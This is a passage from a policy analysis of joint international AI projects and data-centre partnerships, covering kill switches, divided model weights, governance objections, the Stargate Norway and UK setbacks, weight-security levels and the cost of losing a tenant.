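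Forethought proposes dividing the model's weights to close this last gap, "if technically feasible". Chips have to unlock a model's weights to run it, and whoever controls the machines could then try to copy the weights.

Kill switches are simpler but could go wrong in other ways. Suppose any one of nine leaders could shut down the data centres, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or under pressure. If these events were independent, the chance of at least one needless shutdown in a year would be

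1 − 0.98⁹ = 16.6%.

If three leaders had to act together, it would be about 0.06%. But they would also need longer to agree in a real emergency.

### Objections to a joint project

#### Deadlock

Under Forethought's proposal, every deployment would be a major decision, so a group of members could delay models repeatedly. Negotiations between members can take much longer than a model stays current. Intelsat's members spent 27 months rewriting its rules, while Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with a newer version within about three months. To avoid repeated delays, the members could approve general safety tests once and let the manager release any model that passed, unless enough members objected within a few days.

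Intelsat lowered its voting threshold on some subjects when members could not agree, so that the Europeans could not block a decision permanently. This would be riskier for AI, since a member with a good reason to object to a dangerous model would lose its influence just because time had passed. It may be better to keep a high threshold for starting something dangerous and a lower one for stopping it. Two or three founders could then briefly suspend a model, but would need wider support to keep it suspended.

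#### Espionage

More members mean more people who could steal the technology. Klaus Fuchs, one of the most important Soviet spies in the wartime atomic bomb programme, came to Los Alamos with the British mission. Belfield points out that several Americans spied for the Soviet Union too, and that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies. He would reduce the risk by putting the data centre in the United States under American security.

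That would protect the models from outsiders but give the allies no physical control. Forethought's plan has the opposite weakness, because computing spread over several countries is harder to guard. Dividing the weights helps somewhat, since a thief who broke into one country's store would get only an unusable part. The project could also train its models in one or two well-guarded places and distribute only the keys that permit training.

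Strict security would also drive away some researchers, who might have to accept intrusive vetting, limits on foreign travel and windowless offices without personal phones. Foreign researchers, whom the project is partly meant to attract, might be the hardest to clear.

#### American reluctance

The United States may see no need for a joint project. Its companies already have most of the world's AI compute, and in June 2026 it cut off its allies without consulting them. Forethought replies that the United States would give up little, since it would keep a majority, share the costs, gain foreign talent and get the first claim on scarce chips. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely if American leaders come to believe that AI could soon improve itself very rapidly, partly because other countries' threats to obstruct a purely American project would then be more plausible. But it thinks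 American leaders probably won't believe this.

A crisis could persuade the larger members to give smaller ones a say. Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect* that major changes in international institutions require a crisis, as the United Nations required the Second World War. But frightened governments may instead keep dangerous technology to themselves, as the US Congress did with the atomic bomb in 1946. Smaller states would have a better chance of gaining a say if they had agreed on a draft among themselves before the crisis. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat, which strengthened their position and suited Washington, because one negotiation was quicker than many.

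#### The firms' consent

For satellites, the US government controlled all the American rockets and created the company that managed the system. In AI, Chesterman notes, a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. Belfield thinks nationalising these companies would cost trillions of dollars or provoke long legal fights, and that the government would want willing partners in any case.

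Both proposals offer the companies profits and larger training runs than they could afford alone. This may satisfy the company that wins the main contract, but its competitors would have to give up their most advanced work. Belfield would avoid a formal ban by giving the project the newest chips first, but the effect on a company that could not buy those chips would be much the same.

A joint AI project could win over companies that would otherwise lose out by giving every frontier developer a share of the profits. Congress did something similar with Comsat. AT&T had wanted to build its own satellite system, and Congress reserved half of Comsat's shares and six of its fifteen board seats for communications companies. Because most of the companies in an AI project would be American, the smaller states should make sure that any board seats the companies receive do not carry votes on security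 or access.

#### Concentration of power

One project with nearly all the advanced chips would be more powerful than several competing companies. It might try fewer ideas, and whoever controlled it could misuse it. Belfield replies that the cost of frontier AI is already concentrating power in a few companies, and he calls for strong oversight by Congress and the courts. He acknowledges that moving from perhaps four projects to one would concentrate power further.

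Forethought expects the members to restrain one another. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the typical leader in a group is less likely to want this than a single leader picked at random. Each country would also demand safeguards against the others. But this argument applies only to major decisions, and only if the United States needs several other votes to make them. The typical leader has no influence over decisions that the United States can make with its own 52% of the vote.

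The safeguards would also mainly protect the members. Half of the 10% would be divided equally among countries in good standing, so if there were 180 of them, each would get less than 0.03% of the project from that half. These countries would receive some of the profits and a promise about their sovereignty, but no kill switch or part of the weights with which to enforce that promise.

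## Judging whether a partnership is feasible

An agreement can divide the work sensibly and still not produce a working data centre. OpenAI, Microsoft and the British government all announced AI projects in 2025 that had shrunk, changed hands or stalled by late 2026. These projects suggest that six conditions must hold at the same time: power on time, export licences, good enough security, a solvent tenant, public consent, and political terms that survive a change of government.

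A plan can be shaky even if each condition looks fairly safe. If each had a 90% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all six held would be

0.9⁶ = 53%.

In practice the conditions affect one another. A late grid connection, for example, can drive away the tenant.

### Narvik and the British sites

In July 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, near Narvik, with the Norwegian industrial company Aker and the British company Nscale, which builds data centres and rents out their chips. Nscale set a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that the site would start at 230 megawatts and might grow to 520.

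By April 2026 OpenAI had still not closed the deal. Microsoft, which already had a $6.2 billion agreement at the site, took another 30,000 chips, starting in 2027. OpenAI told ITPro that it was going ahead in Norway and would get its computing there through Microsoft, but declined to say whether energy prices or regulation had played a part. Cost may have mattered more, because OpenAI had cut its infrastructure plans from $1.4 trillion to about $600 billion by 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*.

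Norway lost its expected tenant in Narvik but kept the project, because another customer wanted the same power. Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, reported that a contractor had started on three buildings totalling 100 megawatts and planned to finish in 2027. A host that has negotiated access to a developer's models should put that promise in a separate contract, since a new tenant would not have to honour it.

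OpenAI paused Stargate UK in the same month. In a statement quoted in City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*, it said it would proceed when conditions such as regulation and energy costs allowed long-term investment. The main regulatory issue was copyright, since the government had just decided against giving AI developers open access to copyrighted works.

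Energy prices are a believable reason for OpenAI to pause Stargate UK, but probably not the only one. Electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of a large American site, so tripling the price of power would raise the total by about 14%. That increase could lead a developer to choose Norway over Britain, but one that urgently needed capacity might still pay it. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* quotes Bill McCluggage, a former government technology official, who suspected that OpenAI was also reducing its risks before a stock market listing.

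There were warning signs from the start. Nscale had announced only that OpenAI would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips. When OpenAI paused the project, Computer Weekly found no planning application or construction for it at Cobalt Park in north-east England, the only site the companies had named.

Bloomberg reported that Google would take over capacity from Nscale in London, so the deal would not replace the investment in the north-east. Nscale's September share prospectus did not mention any agreement with Google, according to IT之家's *冲刺 IPO，Nscale 的 1030 亿美元数据中心订单高度依赖微软和 Anthropic 两大客户*.

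In a separate British project, Microsoft planned to use 50 megawatts from 2027 at Nscale's £2 billion data centre in Loughton, Essex. The local network company reportedly told Nscale that it could not supply enough power until the early to mid-2030s, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages*. In October 2026 The Telegraph reported that Microsoft had pulled out. Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said its other contracts with Microsoft were unaffected, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale data center deal in UK*.

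Less than three weeks later, however, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had also turned down an option to more than double its contract with Nscale in Texas. Seglsten (2026), in *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*, puts the option's value at tens of billions of dollars. Microsoft may therefore have wanted less capacity from Nscale anyway. According to Capacity Media's *Microsoft ditches more AI data centre leases as spending bubble looms*, Microsoft had allegedly used power delays as grounds for ending leases before. If a host delivers power late, a tenant that is having doubts may be able to end its lease without penalty.

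### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain and the United States signed their Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* for the deal creates no legal obligations and commits no money. It takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a wider trade deal, and either government can end it with 180 days' notice if the two cannot agree on another date.

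Washington suspended the deal three months later. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Britain first had to make substantial progress in the trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. Free Malaysia Today's *US pauses US$40bil technology deal with Britain* (2025) reported that American officials were frustrated with Britain's online safety rules, digital services tax and food standards. Although these complaints had little to do with data centres, the suspension did not breach the agreement, because Britain had signed a text that made cooperation on AI depend on trade.

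The two governments tentatively resumed work in February 2026, starting with nuclear power and fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. In August, after Washington threatened 100% tariffs, Britain signalled that it might reconsider the digital services tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). In late October, Kirkwood still described the revival as partial, with the disputes over the tax and online safety unresolved.

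Britain also changed prime minister during this period. The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had criticised his predecessor's "tech boosterism" before taking office, but he did not cancel the deal. It had already stalled under the two leaders who signed it, so a government should check that an agreement can survive a dispute between the partners as well as a change of leader.

### Evidence and warning signs

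| Condition | Ask for before signing | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Power on time | A grid contract with a date, a capacity and compensation for delay | The developer looks for another source of power |
| Export licences | A licence naming the chips, the quantity and the user | Approvals cover small batches or add conditions |
| Security | A recent break-in test by outside experts | The operator offers only its own assessment |
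| Solvent tenant | Minimum payments, audited accounts and committed loans | A letter of intent does not become a contract |
| Public consent | Final planning permission and an estimate of the effect on electricity bills | Local candidates campaign against the site |
| Lasting political terms | A binding text without unrelated conditions | Officials link the project to another dispute |

#### Power and licences

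At Loughton, warning signs were visible months before Microsoft left, even to people who hadn't seen a contract. In March 2026 The Guardian found that the site was still a scaffolding yard. In August Data Centre Review's *Nscale reportedly targeting $3bn US IPO* reported that Nscale was exploring other sources of power because its 90-megawatt grid connection was late.

A place in the queue for a grid connection is poor evidence that a project will get power. In Britain, 315 data centre projects with a combined demand of 73 gigawatts are waiting for connections, while peak demand for the whole country is about 45 gigawatts. Many of these projects will never go ahead, but a host cannot know which ones will drop out. Norway's queue is also full. Valle (2026), in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*, reports that Nscale's proposed one-gigawatt site there can get power only if other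 projects drop out.

Licences need a similar check, because a framework agreement does not itself deliver chips, as the UAE found while it waited for approvals. The host should wait for the licence before paying for special equipment. It should also ask whether the licence would still apply if the tenant changed. A chip licence might not be enough to serve foreign customers if the House's bill on remote access becomes law. The Senate had not passed the bill by 22 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026).

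#### Security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND rated the protection of model weights by the kind of attacker it would probably stop. The budgets below are RAND's rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | $1 million |
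| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading cyber powers | $10 million |
| SL5 | Those powers' highest-priority operations | $1 billion |

Companies have improved their security since 2024, when Belfield found none at SL3. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic announced protections meant to stop criminal groups, but these fell short of the full SL3 description because they did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. No public register lists which data centres meet which level, so the host has to ask for test results in confidence.

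The security level a site needs depends on what it stores. A site that runs only open-weight models has no secret weights to lose, but it must still protect its users' data. Frontier weights need at least SL3, and SL4 or SL5 if a hostile state wants them.

If a site falls below the developer's security standard, the developer may keep its best models elsewhere. The host should ask in writing which models the developer would run there, and at what level of security. It also needs to know how well the developer protects its other offices and data centres, because a thief could steal the same weights from any of them.

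#### The tenant's money

Microsoft could easily have afforded Loughton, so a tenant's wealth does not guarantee that it will stay. The contract should require the tenant to pay a minimum amount even if it leaves early. Phrases such as "up to" and "explore" usually mean the tenant has no such obligation.

The company between the host and the tenant may be weaker than either. Nscale has signed contracts worth $103 billion, but only $2.6 billion worth were in effect at the end of August 2026, according to IT之家. Microsoft and Anthropic account for 85% of the $103 billion. Anthropic's $44.6 billion contract, for a site in West Virginia, lets Anthropic leave if Nscale misses certain milestones. In the first half of the year, Nscale had sales of $141 million and a net loss of $1.02 billion.

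In autumn 2026 it became harder to raise money. An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. A fall in share prices can stop a project that still needs to raise money, though it does little harm to one that is already funded. Nscale had planned to sell shares in September. Rijo (2026) reported in *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* that in mid-November the company still had no share price and no committed financing for the Anthropic site.

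#### Public consent

American voters favoured limits on data centres in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures that Ballotpedia had counted by 20 November 2026. Such votes tend to happen where opponents have already organised, so the result probably overstates hostility nationwide. But the opposition is widespread enough to delay construction. New York has a one-year moratorium, 16 other states are considering bans, and at least 100 municipalities have passed their own, according to Financial Times figures in LB.ua's *Дональд Трамп пригрозив запровадити величезний податок для компаній* (2026).

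Opponents of data centres worry about electricity bills, water and the character of their neighbourhoods. Technology companies have responded by promising more money for local communities, fewer demands for public subsidies and less secrecy, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows 'tremendous tax' for US firms building data centers* (2026). A host government could make these promises conditions of planning permission. It should also settle who pays for new power lines before the cost reaches residents' bills.

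Foreign hosts may also face this opposition. Kirkwood finds that the British public largely opposes the building programme on which the Tech Prosperity Deal depends.

#### Political terms

American opposition to data centres might push more of them abroad, but President Trump wants to prevent this. On 20 November he threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build them in other countries. *Trump Threatens to Tax Tech Firms That Build Data Centers* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that he had not discussed the idea with his staff and gave no details. The tax may never be enacted, because Congress holds the power to tax and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027.

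Even so, a host that signs now should agree with the firm on who would pay such a tax. It should also ask opposition parties in both countries whether they would keep the agreement. If they won't say, it can plan for a shorter period or ask for more of its benefits early.

### What the loss of a tenant costs

Suppose a data centre company spends $40 billion on a site, and the tenant's rent covers the hardware's depreciation. As in the earlier bargaining example, the hardware cost $26 billion and loses its value evenly over five years, so if the tenant leaves after two years, the company still has $15.6 billion of hardware cost to recover. The other $14 billion paid for land, buildings and power equipment, which last much longer and could serve another tenant.

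A guarantee can move part of this loss to somebody else. If a third party has guaranteed half of the unrecovered cost, it pays $7.8 billion and the owner bears the other $7.8 billion. A host government that gives the guarantee takes on the risk that a foreign company changes its mind. A guarantee may also protect somebody other than the host. For example, Nvidia has guaranteed about $860 million of Nscale's lease obligations, which helps the landlords if Nscale fails to pay but does not replace Nscale's income if a customer leaves.

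A replacement tenant reduces the total loss. Suppose one arrives after six months and pays 70% of the old rent for the remaining 30 months. This equals 21 months at the old rate, which recovers

21 × ($15.6 billion ÷ 36) = $9.1 billion

and leaves a loss of $6.5 billion. Each further month without a tenant would add about $0.3 billion. Narvik shows that a new tenant can arrive quickly when a site has power, but Nscale was still looking for one at Loughton after Microsoft left. If many developers cut back at once, as they might after a long fall in AI shares, the new rent could be much lower.

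The owner can also build in stages. If it installs half the hardware and waits for the tenant to commit before installing the rest, it has spent only $13 billion on hardware when the tenant leaves. The unrecovered cost is then $7.8 billion, half as much as before.

| Arrangement | Owner loses | Guarantor pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $15.6 billion | 0 | $15.6 billion |
| Guarantee for half | $7.8 billion | $7.8 billion | $15.6 billion |
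| Replacement tenant | $6.5 billion | 0 | $6.5 billion |
| Replacement tenant and guarantee for half | $3.25 billion | $3.25 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Two stages, tenant leaves before the second | $7.8 billion | 0 | $7.8 billion |

Building in stages gives the tenant less capacity at first, so the tenant may prefer a country that offers all of it at once. Staging suits a host that is less sure of the tenant than of its own site. The figures also leave out interest and any public spending on the grid. A host that builds a power line for the full site could lose money even if the private owner bears the whole hardware loss, so it should also build the line in stages or charge the tenant for it in advance.

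### Buying access or building a small system instead

Buying access is usually the better choice for a government that has ordinary office work to do, needs AI soon and can tolerate an interruption. It avoids the wait for a grid connection and most of the risk of unused hardware. Owning a chip in a large data centre costs about $17,000 a year, based on Epoch AI's figures and assuming that a one-gigawatt site holds 500,000 chips. Renting a chip at $3 an hour would cost $26,280 for a full year, so renting is cheaper for a government that uses the chip less than about 65% of the time. The real threshold is probably higher, because a small site costs more per chip.

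Leicht warns against relying on ordinary subscriptions for anything strategic, because young companies often change their prices and models. A buyer therefore needs a long-term agreement and a fallback for essential services.

A small domestic system is better for work that must continue during a cut-off or that involves data the government cannot send abroad. It can run open-weight models for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, less than 1% of the cost of the $40 billion site. It also needs no foreign tenant and little power. Isambard-AI uses a tenth of what Microsoft wanted at Loughton. Weaker models are a serious drawback in cyber defence, but Woodward and Rogoyski note that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, so a country can improve its defences considerably before it needs the best model.

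A large partnership makes sense when a country wants frontier AI for its whole economy and can offer electricity or something else the developer needs soon. In return, the country should get reserved computing capacity or access to models. If the contract brings only rent, taxes and jobs, the government should compare it with other uses of the same land and electricity, because it will still have to buy its AI elsewhere.

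A country that cannot yet meet all six conditions can start by buying access to compute and building a small domestic system. Meanwhile, it can secure a grid connection and planning permission, which would also make its site more attractive to another tenant if the first one left.
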